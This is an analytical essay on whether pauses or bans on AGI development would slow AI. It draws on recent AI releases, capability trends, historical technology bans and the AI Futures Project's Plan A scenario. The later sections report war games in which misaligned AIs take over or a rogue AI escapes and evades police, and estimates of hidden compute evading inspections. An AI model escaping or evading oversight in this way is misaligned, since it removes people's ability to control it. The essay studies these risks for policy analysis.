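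| Between Argon and Neon | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By 20 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

The table lists seven models in the 95 days before the call and nine in the ten weeks after it, which shows that releases didn't stop or noticeably slow down. It doesn't prove that they sped up, because the list is incomplete and mixes flagship models with cheaper ones.

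The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* calls Neon the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, while Freedom Bunker gives five weeks. The first count is longer because it starts with the announcement of Argon, which Neon then replaced. The four could also count as one generation in several sizes, since Google describes Carbon as its model for the hardest long projects and Hydrogen as the one for fast everyday work, with Neon in between.

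The released models also got better. In late September, Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 58. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports figures from Google that put Neon third by mid-November, with a score of 61. Those figures give Opus 5.5 a score of 59, so they may not be exactly comparable with the September score. But at least three models had apparently passed the September leader within eight weeks.

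### Why releases lag behind decisions

The September call may still have affected training, because releases reflect decisions that companies made months earlier. After pre-training, a model goes through further training and evaluation before the public can use it, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. A company may then keep the finished system to itself for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June.

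Postponing a training run can take months to affect the number of releases. If pre-training for Anthropic's postponed run starts in January 2027 and all of training takes four to six months, as Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra, the model will be ready for final testing between May and July, and its absence from the list of releases would not be noticeable before then. A count of releases taken in November 2026 mostly reflects decisions companies made in the spring and summer, before Amodei had asked anyone to slow down.

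Companies can also refine their existing models and release them under new version numbers. If pre-training halted, they could keep releasing models at their usual pace for months, and customers might not notice until the improvements began to shrink. A rise in releases after a ban would therefore not prove that the ban had failed.

### What the capability trend can detect

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it measures how capable the best model is, regardless of how many models there are. Its top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the trend since September 2024 has been 14 points a year. Over those two years, the American chip controls, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos and OpenAI's August pause caused no obvious break in the trend.

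But most of the pauses were too short to show up clearly in the index. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, or 0.038 points a day. The table shows how much lower the index would have been if every frontier developer in the world had stopped completely for as long as each measure lasted.

| Measure | Length | Loss if the whole frontier had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
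| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 18 days | 0.7 points |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least 42 days | 1.6 points |

Two editions of Epoch AI's tables give o1 scores of 142.3 and 142.7, and that 0.4-point difference is about as large as the greatest effect OpenAI's September pause could have had. The actual effects of the pauses must have been smaller, since each involved only one company, which stopped only some of its work. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that pauses don't work. A smooth trend after a year-long global halt would be much stronger evidence, because such a halt should reduce progress by about 14 points.

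The published trend also ends in September 2026, when Astra came out, so it doesn't yet cover the period after Amodei's call. Even a large slowdown would take time to become visible. If the rate of progress had halved at the start of September, the best score three months later would be less than two points below the old trend.

Evidence from one company suggests that development was still speeding up. After Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, they estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. They attributed much of the change to help from AI. That year included the months when Anthropic withheld Mythos and the weeks when it paused its riskier training environments. Progress might have been faster without these measures, but any slowdown they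 caused was smaller than the speedup from better research tools.

This trend also complicates any before-and-after comparison. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. If the underlying pace is rising, development could be faster after a pause than before it, even if the pause slowed it. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare the company that paused with a similar one that did not, and the few candidates differ in too many ways.

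### When one company waits

A pause at one company delays the frontier only if that company is ahead, and only until the next one catches up. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some new capability on 1 March and OpenAI would have reached it on 1 April. If Anthropic alone pauses for six weeks, it gets there on 12 April. OpenAI gets there first, on 1 April, so the pause delays the capability by 31 days rather than 42. If the companies had been only a week apart, the delay would have been a week. If Anthropic had already been behind, its pause would only have put it further behind. Copying between companies, or engineers changing jobs, would alter these figures somewhat.

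According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice. But if he is right, Anthropic's four months of restraint mainly reduced its lead over other developers. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety weakens a company's competitive position.

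Amodei hopes that restraint will spread, arguing that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good recruits, and other companies then copy the practice to avoid losing them. There is some support for this. After Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg also said that month that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

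Letting in evaluators, however, is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its place in the race. A few hours after Anthropic announced its postponed training run on 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposals, which did not include a matching delay. Google had released Neon less than two weeks before. If all the American companies had waited together, they could have gained time up to the length of their lead over China, instead of their much smaller leads over one another. UA.News reports that Amodei himself considers voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient.

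## What bans did to other technologies

Restrictions on AI have been too short or too narrow to show what a long ban would do. Governments and scientists have restricted other technologies for years or decades, and the results have varied widely. Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than most experts predicted. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons program after promising to give up such weapons. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although dozens of laboratories could probably have tried. In each case, it is easier to find out what happened than how much of it the ban caused.

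### Nuclear weapons before and after 1970

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, the other members got help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty resembles a ban on new AGI because it was meant to prevent more states from getting nuclear weapons while leaving the existing weapons in place.

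| Years | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1969 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel | One every 4 years |
| 1970–1990 | India, South Africa, Pakistan | One every 7 years |
| 1991–2025 | North Korea | One in 35 years |

On this count, the rate from 1970 to 2025 was about 70% lower than before. The size of the fall depends partly on when Israel is counted as going nuclear, which is disputed because it built its bomb in secret. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates Israel's first weapon to 1967, but *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2011) and the Council on Foreign Relations both include Israel among the states that went nuclear under the treaty. Counting Israel in the later period reduces the fall to 55%. On either count, most of the slowdown came after 1990, when the treaty was already 20 years old and the Cold War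 was ending, with no sudden drop in 1970.

According to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. Summaries of the report differ on whether 16 or 17 countries launched a programme. Start dates are uncertain because governments hide these programmes, but on the usual dates seven of the ten successful states had begun by 1970. The other three, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, began later. At least five more states also began later but had no weapon by 2025, namely South Korea, Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria. So states continued to start programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those programmes failed much more often than earlier ones.

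The forecasts of the 1960s are too unreliable to show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, although its supporters often compare its record with them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni 2021) describes a Defense Department memo from the same year that predicted only eight new nuclear states. Of those eight, which Asterisk lists, four (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built a bomb. Van der Meer points out that many forecasters confused the ability to build nuclear weapons with the wish to have them.

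The treaty also did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. By Asterisk's count, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 of them when the Cold War ended. A ban that stopped newcomers from building AGI but let today's leading developers continue could fail in the same way, leaving a few owners with increasingly powerful systems.

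### How enforcement caught up

At first the treaty set limits but did little to enforce them, and Asterisk compares it to a white picket fence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited only the sites that governments declared, and several states with weapons programmes had not joined. In 1974 India, which was not a member, tested a bomb made with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use.

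The test alarmed the countries that sold nuclear equipment. They agreed on a list of items that a buyer could import only under IAEA inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up rules that give inspectors more information and access, but these apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them. Harsher enforcement has included Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and United Nations sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

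Building serious enforcement therefore took about three decades and two unpleasant surprises. Asterisk presents this as encouraging for AI, since weak first rules can become stronger. The comparison works only if there is as much time to strengthen rules on AI. The compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, whereas the amount of enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb did not.

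Even under the stronger system, a country can leave the treaty and then build a bomb. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty that members could leave at six months' notice, as Miotti proposes, would have the same weakness.

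### Whether the treaty deserves the credit

Treaty members seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that comparison is misleading because governments choose whether to join. Suppose that ten out of 100 states want the bomb and the treaty changes nobody's mind. If those ten refuse to sign and the other 90 join, all of the non-members and none of the members will seek nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had no effect.

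Real governments are harder to sort. Some joined because they had no interest in the bomb, while others wanted one but gave in to pressure from their allies. In some countries, later governments regretted the decision to sign. All of them claim to have peaceful intentions, so researchers can't tell these cases apart by looking at who signed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

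Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its observable characteristics. They then matched very similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and members had a 1.14% chance, which is 83% lower. Members were also less likely to acquire weapons.

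This is much better evidence than a plain comparison of members and non-members, but researchers can match only on what they can see, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide the signs. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks the question may be impossible to settle with statistics. Because there are so few nuclear states, reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a result. The treaty probably did reduce the number of weapons programmes, but the 83% figure is too precise to rely on.

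### Guarantees, sanctions and superpowers

A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because of the United States. It promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, so they had less need for a bomb of their own, and it threatened to punish those that tried to build one. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that such factors may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons more than the treaty did. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that countries that wanted the bomb looked for foreign sellers, and that the two superpowers could block the sales.

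These causes are hard to separate because they often worked together. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975, when the United States was also pressing it to give up its weapons work. Whether a country had a security guarantee doesn't fully predict what it did. France tested a bomb in 1960 although it belonged to the American alliance. Its president, Charles de Gaulle, doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to save French ones. Sweden abandoned its programme without belonging to such an alliance.

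The evidence that economic pressure helped is stronger. Civilian nuclear power usually hasn't led to weapons, even though it gives a country useful skills and a source of plutonium. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives two reasons. A civilian programme makes secret weapons work easier for outsiders to detect, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The Belfer Center's summary of this research notes that Argentina was the only country that already had a working power reactor when it began to pursue weapons. Dependence on foreign AI chips could make countries similarly vulnerable to sanctions, at least if they can't make their own.

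The next few years may test the rival explanation. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) reports growing doubts about American protection "from Warsaw to Seoul". If allies began building their own bombs while the treaty remained in force, that would suggest the American guarantees had done much to restrain them.

If the rival explanation is right, an AGI ban is less likely to work. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. An AGI ban would have to restrain the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build AGI. No stronger state could promise to protect either of them in return, and both are hard to punish with sanctions.

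### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectorate to check that states comply. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. From 1974 it did much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.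 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The ban did not slow the Soviet Union's work. It may have made matters worse, because the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and Soviet planners could expect a lead. That decision came before the treaty and can't be credited to it.

Secrecy was possible partly because nearly everything a germ weapons programme needs, including fermenters, is also needed in a vaccine factory. A small stock of bacteria can also grow into a large one within days. Algorithmic research would be similarly hard to detect, unlike a frontier training run.

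*Our WMD treaties are working* counts the biological convention among the agreements that have curbed the world's worst weapons, though it grants that some had more impact than others. That may be fair to most of the convention's members, but it is too generous to the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is a better model of enforcement. It requires states with chemical weapons to declare their stocks and destroy them by a deadline, and van der Meer reports that experts generally consider its inspections very effective. But Syria's forces used chemical weapons again after the country joined in 2013, so even these inspections can't rule out cheating.

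### Pauses that scientists accepted

Two pauses in biological research resemble the proposed AI pauses more closely than the weapons treaties do. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resist antibiotics or cause cancer. They had no power to punish violators, but the field was small, its members knew one another, and no violations are known.

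The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

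The rules hardly interrupted progress. Genentech opened in 1976, and by 1978 it and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria. Its partners built the insulin gene chemically, and the American guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA in the same way as natural human genes. A rival Harvard team, which used natural DNA, had to do its experiments in a high-security laboratory in England. The rules therefore moved some of the work abroad and favoured the team whose method they did not restrict. Developers under a compute cap would have the same reason to look for methods that the cap doesn't cover.

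The second pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch, known as gain-of-function research. Supporters said the research could show which natural viruses threatened to start a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident could start one. The pause affected 21 existing projects, but the NIH let ten of them continue after a review. A system for reviewing risky proposals individually replaced the pause in December 2017.

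About half of the affected projects therefore stopped for up to three years. The rule had a practical effect because American laboratories depended heavily on federal grants. It did not apply to privately funded researchers or foreign governments, and nobody kept a reliable count of such experiments worldwide, so it is unclear whether the total fell. People also disagreed about which experiments counted. The best-known dispute concerns work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, which the NIH partly funded and judged to be outside the pause. Drafters of an AI law would face similar arguments over what counts as "advanced" or "much more capable".

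An earlier pause in the same field began in January 2012, when influenza researchers volunteered to stop some bird flu experiments for 60 days. It lasted about a year. All three pauses covered a few kinds of experiment in a small academic field. They show that scientists can stop when they share a worry, but they are much weaker evidence about companies that would have to give up their main product.

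### Cloned and edited babies

Bans on human cloning come closest to having prevented the first instance of a technology. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed cloning to produce a child. The United States has no such federal law, although some states do, and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning isn't binding. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in almost 30 years. A religious group claimed in 2002 to have cloned a person but never offered proof.

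The dangers of human cloning and the lack of demand for it probably did more to prevent it than the laws did, and they made the bans easy to maintain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died early or had serious defects. A doctor who tried to clone a person would have needed many egg donors and surrogate mothers, and would probably have caused miscarriages and deaths. Few parents wanted a clone, and infertile couples had better options. Since 2006, scientists have also been able to turn ordinary adult cells into versatile stem cells, which removed one medical reason to clone embryos.

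Gene editing was cheaper and more useful, and a scientist broke the rules on it. CRISPR, developed in 2012, lets researchers change a chosen gene in an embryo, and the child can pass the change on. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but the penalties were weak. In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019 from an embryo he had edited.

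Scientists around the world condemned him. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but there is no sign that he went ahead. No further births from edited embryos have been confirmed.

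The ban therefore failed to prevent the first edited babies, but it may have prevented a wave of imitators. Weak demand is again another plausible reason for the lack of imitators, because parents can avoid most inherited diseases by testing ordinary embryos. Other edited babies may also have been born without the public knowing. The world learned about the twins because a journalist found documents about the project and He Jiankui wanted publicity. A more discreet clinic might have escaped notice, since the equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory. The restraint also does not look permanent, as American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

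### After a ban is lifted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of other technologies for overhang, the rapid catch-up that critics of a pause expect. Its study, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, used several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production. It looked for steady progress, a halt with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast progress back to the old trend. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

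It found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Fibre-optic cables matched the expected pattern better, but progress there had paused because the next design needed three difficult changes at once, not because of an outside ban.

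Alcohol was another candidate, since the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. There are no comparable figures for the cost of making drinks before and after the ban. Americans drank less just after Prohibition ended than before it began, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

AI Impacts offers several reasons why rapid catch-up might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After Asilomar, for example, recombinant DNA remained under stricter rules than before the pause. (AI Impacts describes that pause as covering all recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg asked scientists in his letter to stop only some of them.) Investors and skilled workers may also leave a banned field and return slowly. If the banned technology used a large share of some input, suppliers of that input would sell less and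 might improve it more slowly.

Readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested possible exceptions. One was the US Navy between the world wars, when treaties limited the size of fleets. Other great powers did not show the same pattern, and how much shipping a country builds depends mostly on whether it expects a war.

A more serious criticism, in a comment on the AI Impacts blog, is that AI may differ from the technologies in the sample. In many fields, progress stops when research into the technology itself stops. AI progress, however, may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. A ban might slow the fall in chip prices by reducing demand, but perhaps not by much if people still needed chips to run existing models.

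The criticism is strong because the search included very few real tests. Catch-up requires an outside halt, a full restart and an important input that improves in the meantime. Hardly any of the several hundred graphs met all three conditions, and in the clearest case that did, the land speed record, fast growth followed. The study is good evidence that such situations are uncommon, but weaker evidence of what would happen to AI if governments stopped training for five years, let chip production grow and then removed every restriction. The nearest biological comparison also helps little, because seven months was too short for laboratory equipment to improve greatly.

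### What the successful bans had in common

Four features help explain why some of these bans held better than others: inputs that outsiders could see, few suppliers, weak demand, and agreement that the technology was harmful. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Visible inputs | Few suppliers | Weak demand | Agreed harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | In most states | Yes | Much slower spread |
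| Biological weapons | No | No | In most states | Yes | Soviet programme grew in secret |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | Disputed | Pause of about seven months |
| Gain-of-function research | Partly, through grants | Few funders | Outside a small field | Disputed | About half of the affected projects stopped |
| Human cloning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No confirmed births |
| Edited babies | No | No | So far | Mostly | Three known births |
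| AGI | Yes, for large training runs | Yes, for advanced chips | No | Disputed | No ban yet |

Weak demand seems to matter most in making a ban hold. The ban on human cloning has held without inspectors or scarce materials because very few people wanted to clone anyone. Where demand was strong, as in the Soviet germ weapons programme and North Korea's nuclear programme, wide agreement about the harm did not stop the work. Easily detected inputs and few suppliers helped mainly with countries that were interested in nuclear weapons but not determined to get them.

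AI has the two features that help inspectors. Asterisk suggests that computing power could play the same role as enriched uranium and plutonium do for nuclear weapons, and the supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated. Uranium is easier to police in one respect, because weapons need much more highly enriched uranium than most power stations do. Chips used to train a dangerous model have no similar physical difference from those used to train a harmless one.

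Demand for AI is strong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that tens of firms and countries are developing it, so its spread is much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is also harder to withhold from others, and that most of its uses are likely to be commercial. Governments could reduce demand for AGI by letting people keep using today's models, much as the nuclear treaty allowed power stations. This would satisfy someone who wanted a better search engine or coding assistant, but not a company or army that wanted to be ahead of its rivals.

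People negotiated the nuclear treaty after seeing what happened to Hiroshima, and Asterisk notes that a norm against nuclear weapons developed once people understood the suffering they caused. No AI disaster has had a comparable effect, and experts still disagree about whether AGI would be catastrophic. Agreement might come later, but waiting for similar proof would be a poor plan if the first catastrophe might be too large to recover from.

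The nuclear comparison can also make a ban on AGI look more promising than it is. Four new nuclear states in 56 years count as a good result, but a ban on AGI would fail as soon as the first system appeared. The shortest forecast cited earlier implies a 21% chance of a first AGI each year. If a ban cut that chance by 70%, as much as the rate of new nuclear states fell, the chance of AGI within ten years would drop from 91% to 48%. Such a ban would delay AGI considerably but would not reliably prevent it. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for AI, and the fall in the nuclear rate had several causes besides the treaty.

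Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the four features, especially since nuclear weapons have nearly all of them. The famous cases are also a biased sample. Governments find it easiest to ban things that few people want, so many of the bans that lasted are ones that hardly anyone tried to break. A ban can also look successful because violations go undiscovered, as the Soviet germ weapons programme did in much of the world for over a decade. There may be bias in the other direction too, because a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea due to a ban leaves no record.

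## Forecasts, surveys and scenario exercises

Forecasting how much a ban would slow AI requires judging whether governments would adopt it and whether they would comply with it, and the two answers can be very different. Most of the forecasts below concern a single plan, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, and come from the people who wrote it. They have studied the plan more closely than almost anyone, but they also want it to be adopted.

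### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 90-page, year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes the scenario in detail.

In 2029 the American president proposes cooperation and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, starting with buyers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops. Companies can still serve customers with existing models, but the two countries install devices in each other's data centres to check for training. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most of the world has joined.

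Training resumes in 2030 at a controlled pace, and developers have to publish almost all their research. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable while they work out how to make it trustworthy. In 2040 regulators let developers move carefully towards superintelligence.

As compute grows, breaking the deal would become more dangerous each year, so the authors have each country build its new data centres where its rival could seize them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side moves to seize the other's data centres, and the owners destroy their chips rather than lose them. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

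Plan A does not ban AGI, because it allows AI that matches top experts in every field, and such an AI is an AGI. It could even increase the rate at which new AGI systems are created, since published research would let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier while capability grew more slowly. *AI 2040* comes closest to a ban in Plan S, an indefinite halt that it sketches as an alternative. One author said on LessWrong that AI Futures Project had included Plan S because it "might even be better than Plan A".

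### What a written scenario can test

The authors wrote a story because they think many AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. Writing a story is a useful test of whether the steps fit together. For example, the deal in the story let compute keep growing, so it needed protection against a sudden race, and the data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to provide it.

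Writing the steps down also makes it easier to see when they are in the wrong order. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the plan in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in late July. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China, because a company might make a breakthrough during the negotiations, and because China would be more likely to take the offer seriously if America had already made some sacrifices.

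A story can be consistent and still very unlikely. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan has an 11% chance of succeeding. Extra details make a story easier to believe, even though each one could turn out differently.

*AI 2040* also assumes its most doubtful step, that an American president would offer such a deal, and examines only whether China might accept it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, America is wise "by narrative fiat" while other countries behave as they naturally would. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change that the policy depends on. He is right about whether the policy would be adopted, but the scenario can still show what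 would happen after a deal.

### Whether governments would adopt it

The authors think Plan A will probably not happen. Five of them estimated the chances of each main course the United States might take. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated what would happen if the country attempted each plan starting in early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
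|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+: American regulation without a deal | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% |
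| S: indefinite halt | No separate figure | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact figures. The chances of adoption are also uncertain. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, slightly higher than the range in the table, and according to Lawfare he has changed his estimate since the plan came out. The estimates come from five colleagues who worked on the same document, not from a survey of experts, and their agreement that the plan is unlikely is more informative than the exact percentages.

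Kokotajlo thinks any major deal with China is unlikely. He suspects Chinese leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and expect their position to improve with time. They might change their minds if they saw more dangerous incidents, or if they realised that America's larger supply of chips would keep it ahead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, while the United States would keep its lead in compute.

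Kokotajlo is more hopeful about how quickly politics can change. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation before it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which he takes as a sign that governments can reverse themselves quickly. He says that experts in Washington are good at judging what is possible now but not what will be possible in a few years. That is a fair reason not to rule out a deal, but an order to one American company is a much smaller step than opening the country's data centres to Chinese inspectors.

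In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. This suggests that a politician who wanted to slow AI down would have some public support. But people who think AI is developing too fast might want anything from more safety tests to a permanent ban, and respondents didn't have to weigh a slowdown against its costs.

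Poll results on a ban could depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Should companies wait until superintelligence is proven safe?" invites agreement, while "Should America stop building advanced AI if China might continue?" draws attention to the main objection. Even people who signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* disagreed about whether it called for a ban, so a poll that used its text could not establish how many people want one.

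### What happened in the war games

By July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues had run about 100 war games in which people played governments, AI companies and AI systems. Most scenarios began a few months before AI could automate AI research. The players took six or seven turns, covering about a year, and tried to act as their government or company would.

In the scenario exercises, American companies usually raced one another and China, the president fought the companies for control, and superintelligent AIs existed by the end. The public was often very angry but seldom achieved much, which is another reason not to read too much into a poll.

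In a substantial minority of the games, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, by which time it was usually too late. Three or four games ended similarly, with most data centres off, an international group planning a slower restart, one or both superpowers running a small secret project, and a rogue AI moving between ordinary computers to avoid the police.

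Another ten or so games started with the two countries having informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but they provide no evidence about whether countries would adopt such a deal, because the organisers assumed it. They are more useful for showing how a deal might fail. In one recent game, the countries restricted compute without requiring companies to open up their research, and made little progress on safety for several years. A new administration then removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo says something like this happened roughly twice. In another game the AIs were obedient, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

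The games can reveal moves that the authors hadn't thought of, and they show that players under pressure sometimes choose a shutdown. But an outcome that occurs in four games out of 100 doesn't necessarily have a 4% chance of happening in reality. Players don't face the real consequences of their choices, and in many games the person playing the AIs decided whether those AIs were safe. The shutdowns may also have come late partly because most games began only months before AI could take over AI research.

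### Whether the countries would keep to it

According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. If the 48% figure applies however the deal comes about, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and still have it in good order ten years later is only about 2–8%.

Past agreements give some reason for pessimism. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The authors therefore want to finish the dangerous part of AI development within a decade or two, before their own deal falls apart. *Agreements Have a Clock* models even shorter cooperation, lasting less than 19 months in its main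 example.

AI Futures Project is more confident that secret cheating would fail. It worked through a case in which China hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and put the chance of success below 10%. To succeed, the project would have to stay hidden and make progress fast enough to matter. A reader replied that China might join and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the secret project never won. This is a good objection, because a low chance of success makes cheating less attractive but doesn't remove the incentive if the project costs little and is unlikely to be caught.

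The 1% of compute that stays hidden could also support large training runs. Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of the world's compute in the scenario is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so 1% is about 2.8 million. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips could repeat GPT-6 Astra's estimated training computation in about five days. The hidden share may also be larger than 1%, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected a search to miss about 5% of today's chips.

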